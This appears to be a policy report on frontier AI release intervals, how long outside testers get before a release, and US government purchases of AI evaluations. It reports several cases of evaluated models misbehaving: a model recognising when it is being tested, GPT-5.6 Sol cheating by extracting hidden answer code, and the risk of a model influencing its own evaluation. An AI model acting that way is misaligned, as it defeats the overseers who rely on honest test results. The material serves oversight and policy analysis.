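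The gaps between record-setting models differ by index. In the chronology Keenable used, the average of the latest five gaps fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. In Epoch's list, the last five gaps average 41 days. Both of these latest averages are much longer than the 4 days between entries in the full tracker.

In the second half of 2026, flagship models came out further apart but improved more from one to the next, so counting releases would have given the false impression that progress had slowed. Fable 5.2 scored 174, 11.5 points more than Fable 5 had 153 days earlier, which is about twice the rate of improvement in Epoch's trend. When Epoch extended that trend to mid-November, it expected a record of about 168, and 174 was at the very top of its 90% range.

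### Which releases need a new test

The interval that matters to a testing body is the time between releases of models that need a new test. A model needs one if it may be more dangerous than the models already tested, or if its safeguards are different. No tracker counts releases this way, and the flagship table only approximates it.

The table leaves out some cheaper models that overtook their developer's flagship. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025, when the best Opus model had 144.4. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 in August 2026, against 154.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it called its most intelligent Flash model. Adding these three would cut the average combined gap only from 26 days to 23, but would split Google's 236-day gap into gaps of 175, 20 and 41 days.

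Point releases, which SwiftAlerts left out, can matter a great deal for security. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives results for Mythos, the version of each model with fewer restrictions. From Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, the score on a test of rediscovering known software flaws rose from 78.3% to 89.6%, and the score on another cyber test rose from 61.7% to 76.3%.

Safeguards can also change without a new model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, except that Fable 5 has limits on what its users can do. One test of underlying abilities could therefore cover both, but Fable 5's safeguards need a separate test. Anthropic later loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, which probably calls for another safeguard test, although a count of releases would not include this change.

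A new test does not always need a new purchase, because a set of questions can be reused until it becomes too easy or a new danger appears. New flagships therefore set the pace for running tests, and large rises in capability set the pace for buying new ones. If a set of questions lasted for a five-point rise, the tester would have needed a replacement about every four months at Epoch's trend, or every two months at the pace from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. A new competitive contract takes three to six months from a complete request. (Five points is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how quickly safety tests wear out on this scale.)

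### The end of 2026

Google released four Gemini 4 models in 36 days, according to its dates for general availability: Argon on 13 October, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, counted four releases in seven weeks in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The table leaves out Hydrogen and Neon because they are faster, cheaper models. But Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third among all models, and a testing body might well want to examine it.

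Argon will also be available for only 63 days after its general release. From 15 December, Google will send all requests for Argon to Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's notices. If an agency had issued a solicitation on the day of Argon's general release and taken 90 days to sign the contract, the defence median for a small stand-alone contract, Argon would no longer have been available when it signed.

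On 30 November, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The pause will probably affect release intervals more directly than the training delay, because it has no fixed end and applies to models that Anthropic has already finished. The effect won't show up in the figures right away. At Anthropic's recent pace of one flagship about every 77 days, the next one after Fable 5.2 would not have been due until late January 2027. If the pause lasts well beyond that and the other two developers keep to their pace, the average gap between flagships from all three would grow noticeably. From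 9 July to 17 November, the three developers released a flagship every 22 days on average, and without Anthropic's models the average would have been 33 days.

The effect of the training delay is harder to predict. Developers can improve an existing model with further training and release it under a new version number, so starting one model six weeks late need not delay the next release by six weeks. The pause may also give testers more time with each model, if Anthropic shares finished models with them while it works on the filters.

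## How long testers have before a release

In recent cases with published figures, outside testing organisations spent between three working days and three weeks on a frontier model before it came out. Government testers were mostly at the shorter end of that range.

Most of these figures come from Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list he compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked. The list includes only published durations, so it may not be typical of the industry. Its entry for Opus 4.6 matches Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also puts the testers' time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a week or less. The other entries rest on passages Chen quotes from system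 cards and testers' reports.

### Documented access windows

Each access window in the tables runs from the first known day of access or testing to the release. A dash means the source gives no figure.

These are the government cases.

| Model and release date | Tester | Access window | Active testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week |
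| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | – | Within one week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days, on misalignment |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | – | Within one week |

The private testers are METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and other misaligned behaviour; and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks.

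| Model and release date | Tester | Access window | Active testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | At most 7 days |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks |
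| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo | 12 days | – |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | At least 21 days | 8 days |

Active testing time was shorter than the access window wherever both figures are available. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April, two weeks before release, and METR sent OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release.

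Some older testing projects lasted longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release. But Chen notes that the sources do not show how long any individual had access, so these periods are hard to compare with the ones in the tables.

The longest testing window in the tables is the 28 days METR had with GPT-5 before its release, much less time than a typical purchase takes. A small stand-alone defence contract takes a median of 90 days from the solicitation. An order under a standing contract takes a median of 18 days, which would have left only ten of the 28 days for delivery and testing.

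The testing windows are also short compared with the gaps between releases. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, but Apollo first received a version of it only 12 days before the release. A slower release pace wouldn't automatically give testers more time, because a developer could release models half as often and still give testers one week with each. Testers' time depends more directly on how early the developer has a near-final version and is willing to share it.

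### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

Several outside organisations, including UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo, tested Opus 4.6 before its release. The system card describes what these three managed to do.

UK AISI tested whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally, and found no sabotage. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI learned all this in three working days, but it had audited earlier Claude models, so it probably had most of the tasks ready. It warned that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and had not looked at other ways a misaligned model could cause harm.

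The three days cover only this work on misalignment. Anthropic also credits UK AISI and CAISI with assessments of weapons-related capabilities, cyber capabilities and safeguards, so UK AISI may have spent more time on the model overall.

CAISI did its biology red-teaming and its cyber tests over one week each, possibly the same week. In the cyber tests, the model attempted hundreds of challenges on its own and helped specialists with real tasks. While testing, CAISI found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in existing software.

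Apollo received one version of the model on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January, which left eight weekdays before the release. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so its good behaviour is weak evidence. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

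The short window alone does not explain Apollo's decision. UK AISI faced the same difficulty. Opus 4.6's outputs mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of UK AISI's interactions, but when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time. UK AISI published its results with a warning that the model might behave differently outside a test, while Apollo held back. If Apollo had already had tests that the model could not recognise, eight weekdays might have been enough to report something. Without them, it needed time to develop new tests. It did not say how long that would be, but it could well have been longer than any window in the tables.

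*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued that outside testers could not do their job properly in the few days they had, with new models arriving every month or two.

### What testers can do in a week

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can use public benchmarks, existing prompts and basic red-teaming to find obvious weaknesses and roughly gauge a model's abilities. They usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom software around the model or repeat runs that failed. The main danger is a false negative, where testers miss a dangerous ability because they never get the model to perform well enough to show it.

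A short test can be adequate for a model that resembles an earlier one. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that followed it. In its report on the later model, METR relied on its earlier finding that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks. It therefore only had to judge whether the new model was a small enough step for this finding to hold, and it concluded that it was.

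Human studies are harder to fit into a week. Anthropic ran two trials to measure how much Opus 4.6 helped people with biology. In one, 20 biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write a report on a novel biological workflow, and several experts graded the reports. In the other, specialists had three days to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Although participants worked for three days at most, Anthropic ran both trials on an earlier version of the model because they took longer than automated tests. Recruiting and grading probably account for much of the extra time.

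An outside tester with one week before release would need participants and graders ready on the first day. The other option is to test an earlier version and check that it is close enough to the final one. Anthropic did this, comparing the two versions' scores on automated tests.

Changing the schedule between studies also makes the results harder to compare. In the virus trial, participants with Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, against 0.61 for those with Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 participants had four days instead of three, and Anthropic said differences in conditions might explain part of the gap.

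Even tests prepared in advance can fail on a new model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longer tasks, and METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. METR did not attribute the problem to a lack of time, but a tester who finds such a fault a few days before a release has little chance of fixing the tasks and rerunning them.

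Developers can run short of time too, even though they have access to their own models throughout training. Anthropic skipped three of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public cyber benchmark, because of infrastructure and timing constraints. Under time pressure, its staff also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing that same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own evaluation, but judged the risk small in this case.

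### The 20-business-day benchmark

In the passage that Chen quotes, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing period for most of the risks it covers and most ways of testing for them. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for a narrower group of models, saying that testers often need at least 20 business days for "substantially novel systems".

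Twenty business days is four weeks, and most of the documented cases fall far short of that. UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 five working days before its release. UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5; each period included six weekdays. METR first had access to GPT-5 20 weekdays before the release, although Chen found it unclear whether the access lasted until release day. METR's active testing took three weeks, or about 15 business days, so even this case meets the 20-day benchmark only if the whole period from first access to release counts.

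Time is one of the few kinds of access for which such a figure exists. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the Code asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that there is no agreement on how much access is sufficient for independent testers. A tester with four weeks might still have no access to a version of the model without safeguards, or to the model's internal workings.

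Charnock and colleagues favour longer windows because testers could then design tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat runs to get more reliable results. Their case rests on reasoning, not on measurements of how much more testers find in 20 days than in five. It also assumes that staffing stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work.

That assumption may not hold for a small team that tests several developers' models. UK AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, during that month's cluster of flagship releases. At the average pace of one flagship every 26 days, a team covering the three largest developers would have slightly more than one 28-day window open on average, and during a cluster it might have three. The extra days would help much less if the same few people had to split them between models.

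Longer windows also have drawbacks for developers. Charnock and colleagues mention the staff needed to support testers and a possible delay to the release. The model may also change a good deal in four weeks, so that testers examine a different version from the one the public gets. UK AISI dealt with this for Opus 4.6 by later confirming that its findings on the early version seemed representative of the final one.

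### American agreements and the June 2026 order

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match new instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI plan.

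The announcement doesn't say how many days of access CAISI will get. It says that the agreements allow tests in classified environments and assessments after release, and that evaluators from other parts of government may take part. CAISI could use the assessments after release to finish work that didn't fit into the access window, though the results would come too late to affect the original release.

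Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, by 1 August. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using a classified process for testing cyber capabilities. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners.

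Three details of the order affect how much time testers would get:

- Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the framework.
- The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. The public may get it later, so the access window as defined here could be longer than 30 days.
- The order gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. Access for the government under the order would not necessarily mean access for CAISI.

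A full 30 days would meet the European benchmark, ignoring public holidays, because any 30 consecutive days include at least 20 weekdays. An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes the cut from 90 days to 30 as the only significant change from the draft.

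Testers would have had enough time for some purchases with 90 days, the defence median for a small stand-alone contract. But 90 days would have been longer than the usual gap between flagship models at OpenAI or Anthropic. If either company had given the government the full 90 days each time, it would often have had a second model in government testing before it could release the first. With 30 days, an agency can't count on having time to sign a new contract after it receives the model.

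The order rules out a mandatory licence, but the government soon showed it could also act after a release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. RUSI attributes this partly to a disagreement over a possible way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users for 19 days, longer than most of the access windows in the tables.

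### Access since May 2026

There is less public information about access windows for models released since May 2026 than for earlier models. The best documented of the newer models is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in stages while the agencies were still designing the voluntary framework.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, OpenAI began the release on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government which partners were taking part. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that only those approved by the White House had access at first. General release followed on 9 July.

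METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, so it must have had the model at least 13 days before general release. It had access to the final version, a version with safeguards removed and the model's raw reasoning, but its report doesn't include the date its access began. SecureBio tested two early versions and one without safeguards, and OpenAI's account of that testing doesn't include dates either. OpenAI said it would continue testing safeguards during the 13-day preview. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then held a 13-day preview, the government would have the model for 43 days before the public did.

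For the later models, the record consists mostly of publication dates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 22 September report on Claude Opus 5.5, written in partnership with Anthropic, but doesn't say how long METR had access to the model. It lists no model reports between those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, a period in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released ten flagship models.

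METR ran broader risk assessments in 2026, one from February to March and another from August to October. Assessments on that schedule can address questions that a few more days before a release would not settle, such as whether training has taught a model to hide bad behaviour from its developer's monitoring. METR argued in its GPT-5.6 report that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't answer this question, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

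## The US purchase of chemical, biological and cyber tests in 2025

In 2025 NIST bought outside help with two kinds of model test for its AI testing centre. The first recorded order for chemical and biological tests took effect at least 343 days after NIST first made the need public. The wait for cyber tests was at least 213 days, and NIST placed that order under a cybersecurity contract it had signed in 2023. NIST used ordinary competitive procedures for both, so it might have bought faster in an emergency.

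### What NIST asked for

Both purchases began with a market-research notice, in which an agency describes what it may buy and asks what companies could offer. For the chemical and biological tests, NIST asked for replies by Wednesday 13 November 2024. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeking Sources to Develop AI Risk Assessment Tools*, NIST posted the notice on a Friday, which must have been 8 November or earlier.

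Companies could offer to do most of the work that a testing body has to get from outside: writing question-and-answer sets, red-teaming models, running human uplift studies in laboratories, testing models before and after release, and developing new methods, for example to test how well a model helps with biological design. A company needed to cover only one of these tasks, but it had to have assessed frontier models for chemical or biological risks before, and its technical staff needed three to five years of experience. In 2024, probably few companies had done such an assessment.

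For the cyber tests, NIST set a deadline of 31 January 2025. It was interested in automated tests built on realistic hacking tasks, data on how long the same tasks take human experts, and simulated networks for models to attack. It also asked about tools for turning existing material, such as public code, into new tests. These tools could shorten later waits by letting the centre make some tests without another purchase.

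On 5 March 2025 NIST (2025) posted a third notice, about tests of AI systems' ability to do AI research, and gave companies ten days to reply. The notice does not appear to have led to a contract.

### From the first notice to the first order

NIST announced the chemical and biological purchase on 2 April 2025, in *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). It expected to issue the solicitation about seven days later, but issued it after 20. NIST signed agreements with five companies on 14 August, and the first recorded order took effect on 17 October.

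| Stage | Dates | Days | Flagship releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research and planning | By 8 November 2024 to 2 April 2025 | At least 145 | At least 3 |
| Advance notice | 2 to 22 April 2025 | 20 | 1 (o3) |
| Bidding | 22 April to 17 June | 56 | 1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| Choosing the companies and signing | 17 June to 14 August | 58 | 2 (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5) |
| From the agreements to the first recorded order | 14 August to 17 October | 64 | 0 |
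| Whole purchase | | At least 343 | At least 7 |

The release counts from April 2025 onwards are based on the flagship table above, which starts too late to cover the first stage. The three models in the first row are GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No flagship came out during the last stage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a non-flagship model, came out on 29 September.

The longest stage by far was the one before the April notice. Some of that time may be due to the change of president. In 2024 NIST had justified the purchase by President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the April notice no longer mentioned it. Still, NIST got from its first notice to the solicitation in about 165 days, while Guarnero's Navy schedule allows 260 days for the same preparation. (The comparison flatters NIST a little, because the Navy starts counting when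 staff identify the need, and NIST's staff must have done that before they posted anything.)

If the signing of the agreements counts as the award, the purchase had a PALT of 114 days, only a third of the full lead time. That PALT is somewhat shorter than the 130-day defence median for new standing contracts under $50 million, although GAO excluded agreements of this kind from its data. The first order came 178 days after the solicitation, close to the six months that the defence medians suggest for a new standing contract and its first order.

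### The reopened bidding

NIST treated the work as a commercial service and used simplified procedures, although custom tests of weapons knowledge are not an everyday product. It also classed the work as professional support instead of research, a category with much shorter award times in the defence data. Because the purchase was classed as commercial, NIST did not have to allow at least 30 days for bids, and it gave companies 17 days, until 9 May.

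NIST amended the solicitation on 29 April, 2 May and 6 May to answer companies' many questions, with the last answers coming three days before quotes were due. The deadline passed, and the notice still showed it on 29 May, when NIST reopened the bidding with a fourth amendment. This amendment changed the statement of work, the instructions to bidders and the main contact person, and set a new deadline of 17 June. Companies ended up with 56 days to submit quotes, although the simplified procedures had allowed NIST to give them fewer than 30.

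The public notice includes no reason for the change. The questions may have revealed gaps in the description of the work, or the centre's plans may have changed shortly before it became CAISI in June. Reopening the bidding delayed the deadline by 39 days. If NIST had received usable quotes on 9 May and taken the same 58 days to choose, it would have signed on 6 July, before Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out, and the PALT would have been 75 days.

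NIST might have avoided some of this by showing companies a draft solicitation first. Guarnero's Navy schedule allows 60 days for a draft and questions about it. NIST does not appear to have circulated one, though it had about 20 weeks to do so between the market-research replies and the April notice. If it had, companies would have asked their questions during those weeks, when the purchase was waiting anyway.

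### The missing approvals

NIST also warned bidders that it could not award a contract without approvals it did not yet have. Executive Order 14222, which set up the "Cost Efficiency Initiative" of President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency, required approvals from NIST and the Commerce Department, and some were still missing. If they never came, NIST could cancel the solicitation, and it would not reimburse companies for their bidding costs.

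NIST asked for quotes while approvals were still pending, which probably saved time. But companies had to decide whether to prepare a quote for a purchase that might never happen. A large contractor can absorb that wasted work more easily than a small nonprofit with the right biologists.

There is no public record of when NIST received the approvals. The warning was still in the notice on 29 May, but this is weak evidence that NIST was still waiting, because it evidently left old text in place. The same notice still predicted a solicitation in about seven days, more than five weeks after NIST had issued one. NIST must have had the approvals by 14 August. Waiting for them could account for much of the 58 days between the final deadline and the signing, or for none of that time.

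### What a basic ordering agreement settles

The five companies were Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Each received a basic ordering agreement, and NIST set a total ceiling of $3 million.

Agencies use a basic ordering agreement when they expect to need a kind of work but do not yet know exactly what, how much or at what price. The agreement speeds up later awards by setting the contractual framework in advance, according to *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a page from Federal Compass, a company that tracks federal contracts. The framework covers the general terms, a description of the type of work, and a method for pricing and placing orders, so the two sides don't have to negotiate every clause again for each job.

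The agreement doesn't commit NIST to buy anything, and it reserves no money. For each order, NIST still has to describe the job, agree on a price and find the funds. Because the agreement doesn't fix prices, NIST could place an order within a day only if it had already settled the details of the job with one of the companies.

Federal Compass lists one order under SecureBio's agreement, for $331,800, effective 17 October. This was 64 days after the signing, more than twice the longest access window in the published cases, METR's 28 days with GPT-5. So even with the agreement in place, NIST did not buy anything within the time testers usually get with an unreleased model. It may have been able to order faster. NIST has not published the date on which it asked SecureBio for an offer, and it could have spent most of the 64 days deciding what to order.

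One of the other four companies might have received an earlier order, though some evidence suggests Signature Science did not. On 21 October, Signature Science (2025) announced its selection, offered uplift studies and red-teaming, and wrote that CAISI "will use" the agreement to issue orders. It did not mention having received one.

An agency that knows its first job in advance can ask for prices on it in the original solicitation, then place the order on the day it signs the agreements. This would have saved NIST up to 64 days. It would not help with dangers that nobody foresaw when the solicitation went out, and an open-ended agreement should be most useful for those.

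The $3 million ceiling limits what NIST can do with the agreements. Over the full five years they could run, it averages $600,000 a year for question sets, red-teaming and laboratory studies combined. SecureBio's order used 11% of the ceiling.

### The cyber order

NIST had another way to buy the cyber tests. On 1 December 2023, it had awarded a standing contract for cybersecurity and privacy support, known as CAPSS, to Analygence, a Maryland company since renamed Tharros (NIST, 2023). CyberESI and Electrosoft also hold the contract. It runs for five years with a ceiling of $125 million, according to ExecutiveBiz.

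NIST used CAPSS to order "evaluation tasks" from Analygence for the cyber capabilities of frontier models. HigherGov, another company that republishes federal contract data, lists the order as worth up to $2,095,338. NIST received two bids. It pays by the hour and committed $813,700 at the start, about 39% of the maximum.

The posting date of the cyber market-research notice is uncertain, so the fairest comparison starts from the day replies were due.

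| | Chemical and biological tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Market-research replies due | 13 November 2024 | 31 January 2025 |
| Route | New agreements with five companies | Order under a contract that three companies already held |
| First recorded order takes effect | 17 October 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| Days between | 338 | 213 |
| Value of the order | $331,800 | Up to $2,095,338 |

The cyber purchase took 125 fewer days than the chemical and biological one and covered about six times as much work. NIST seems to have planned the two in the same round, since it gave them nearly adjacent internal numbers, 053 and 055, in a series of new requirements for 2025. This makes it more likely that the contracting route explains the difference in speed. NIST bought the cyber tests through a standing contract, so it didn't need to issue a public solicitation or sign new agreements. In the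 chemical and biological case, those steps took 134 days from the April notice.

Two purchases are too few to establish how much time the contract saved. The change of president may have delayed the chemical and biological purchase more than the other one, because NIST had started it more than two months earlier. HigherGov gives a reference number but no date for the request that NIST sent to the CAPSS companies, so the order's PALT can't be calculated.

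NIST had probably signed the order by 26 August, when HigherGov's record of it was last modified. As a rough estimate, if the order took the 35 to 48 days that small orders typically take in the Army, Navy and Air Force, NIST would have sent out the request in July. That would be more than five months after the market-research replies, and most of the wait would again have come before the stage that PALT measures.

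NIST may have spent some of those months choosing how to buy the tests. Its market-research notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Cyber Capabilities of AI Models*, was open to companies of every size and was meant to prepare for a possible new competition. The contract NIST eventually used, CAPSS, was already 14 months old when the replies came in. If NIST had decided in January to use CAPSS, it might have had its cyber tests under way by the spring, before Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 came out.

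The faster route limited NIST to the three companies already on CAPSS. NIST had picked them more than a year earlier for general cybersecurity and privacy work, in a competition open only to small businesses. NIST had asked the wider market for companies with experience of assessing frontier models' cyber risks, and one of the three may well have had that experience. There was no obvious equivalent to CAPSS for the chemical and biological tests, and a new competition let NIST bring in SecureBio, which also tests models for OpenAI.

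Both purchases finished late in the fiscal year. The agreements and the cyber order came within about two weeks of each other in August. The time of year, one of Gill and Hawkins' predictors of lead time, may have hastened the completion of both purchases. If so, starting either one a month earlier might not have finished it a month sooner.

### How long the contracts last

The base period of the chemical and biological agreements ran from 18 August 2025 to 17 August 2026. NIST could then extend them by one year up to four times, until August 2030. The cyber order ran from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026, and HigherGov lists no option to extend it.

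Thirteen flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came out during each of these one-year periods. The best score in the flagship table rose from GPT-5's 150.0 to Claude Fable 5's 162.5. If a set of questions stayed useful until the best score had risen five points (the illustrative figure used earlier), a set ready in August 2025 would have needed replacing twice before the year ended. NIST could order replacements under the agreements, but at 64 days per order, it would have had to request the next set well before the old one needed replacing.

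The options let NIST continue with the same companies without a new competition. Otherwise, given a full lead time of 343 days, NIST would have needed to publish the first notice for a replacement by 8 September 2025, three weeks after the agreements began, to avoid a gap.

NIST does not appear to have announced whether it used the first option in August 2026. If it did not, it would have lost its quickest known way to order chemical and biological tests after a single year, in which Federal Compass recorded one order, to SecureBio. Cyber testing is less at risk because CAPSS runs until late 2028. Analygence's order was due to end on 31 August 2026, the day before Claude Fable 5.1 came out, but HigherGov shows only 8% of the CAPSS ceiling used, so NIST has plenty of room to place another order.

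By the time SecureBio's order took effect, NIST was already considering a broader contract. On 23 September 2025, 40 days after signing the five agreements, NIST (2025) posted market research for a contractor that could design, generate and curate datasets for testing AI. The topics again included cyber, chemical and biological security, along with fraud, software engineering, deception, sycophancy and models' geopolitical preferences. A contract that broad would let NIST order tests for a new danger without first finding another contract that covered it. The notice also suggests that NIST did not expect that summer's purchases to meet all its needs for long.

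The public record doesn't show what SecureBio and Analygence delivered, when they delivered it, or which models CAISI tested with it. CAISI has good reasons to keep the tests secret, but publishing the delivery dates would be much less risky. Without those dates, the 343 and 213 days are only minimum waits, because they end at the signed order and exclude the time needed to write and check the tests. SecureBio's work would have come too late for GPT-5.1, the first flagship released after the order, if it took more than four weeks, and too late for the whole November cluster if it took more than 38 days. CAISI still tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release that month.

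## The US search for open-weight model hosting in 2026

In February 2026 NIST began looking for a company to host open-weight models for CAISI. It planned to award a contract by 30 June, but it does not appear to have published a solicitation or an award. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April anyway and published the results a week after the model's release.

### Why testers need hosting

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once an open-weight model is released, anyone can run or modify its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A testing body therefore no longer needs the developer's agreement, and it can often remove the model's safeguards itself.

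Hosting an open-weight model requires large computers. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its files take up 865 GB (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, so at least seven are needed to hold the model.

Someone also has to set the model up correctly, because a mistake can make it look weaker than it is. For example, if the hosting software garbles the model's requests to use tools, the model will fail agent tests it could have passed, and testers may report that it lacks a dangerous ability.

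The developer's own online service is an easier option. DeepSeek (2026) made V4 Pro available through its service on the day it released the weights. However, testers who use such a service send every test question to the developer's servers, which is a serious drawback if the questions are secret.

### What NIST asked for

NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a market-research notice of 24 February, lists seven requirements. The most demanding is that the company support newly released models within their first few business days. The company must also offer many models by default and add others quickly when CAISI asks, so that CAISI does not need a new purchase for each model.

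CAISI wanted to increase its use quickly without reserving all the capacity in advance. This suits testing because a team may run thousands of tasks one week and very few the next. If CAISI had to reserve enough machines for its busiest week, it would pay for many that sat idle in other weeks.

The company needed a checklist for confirming that it was running each model correctly. It was not allowed to keep CAISI's prompts or the models' answers, a restriction that would help keep secret tests out of future training data. It also had to be reliable and charge ordinary market prices.

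On 10 March NIST revised the notice and added three more requirements:

- CAISI wanted to prompt models without a chat template, the formatting that separates a user's words from the model's. Testers can then give the model any text to continue, which may get around refusals that it learned in conversations.
- It wanted direct access to the graphics processors (GPUs), so that it could run its own software on them. It could use this to retrain a model, for instance.
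- The company had to follow NIST's security standard for sensitive unclassified information and keep all equipment, storage and processing in the United States.

The security rules probably exclude some of the hosting companies that would otherwise be quick and cheap.

NIST posted the revision on the day replies were due and extended the deadline by six days, to 16 March. The late revision in the 2025 chemical and biological purchase had added 39 days, so discovering a missing requirement during market research causes a much shorter delay than discovering it later.

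### A 126-day purchase for a service that responds in days

NIST expected to issue its solicitation, a request for quotations, by the end of March and to award the contract by the end of June. It kept both dates when it revised the notice. On that schedule, the award would come at most 126 days after the first notice. The first orders in the two 2025 test purchases took much longer, at least 343 and 213 days.

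The first part of this schedule looks optimistic. NIST left itself only 15 days after the final replies to choose a contracting route and write the request. The same step took 160 days in the chemical and biological purchase, though the change of president complicated that purchase, and a new test of weapons knowledge is harder to describe than rented computing.

The second part, from request to award, was more ordinary. If NIST had issued the request on 31 March and made the award on 30 June, the procurement administrative lead time (PALT) would have been 91 days, almost exactly the defence median for a small stand-alone contract.

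NIST would have had to wait only once, because the contract would also cover later models. But six of the main open-weight models listed earlier came out during those 126 days, one every 21 days on average. All six appeared after 31 March, when the request for quotations was due, four of them in April. Even if NIST had used an existing standing contract and taken the 35 to 48 days typical of small orders in the Army, Navy and Air Force, a request issued on 31 March would have led to an order between 5 and 18 May, too late for the April releases.

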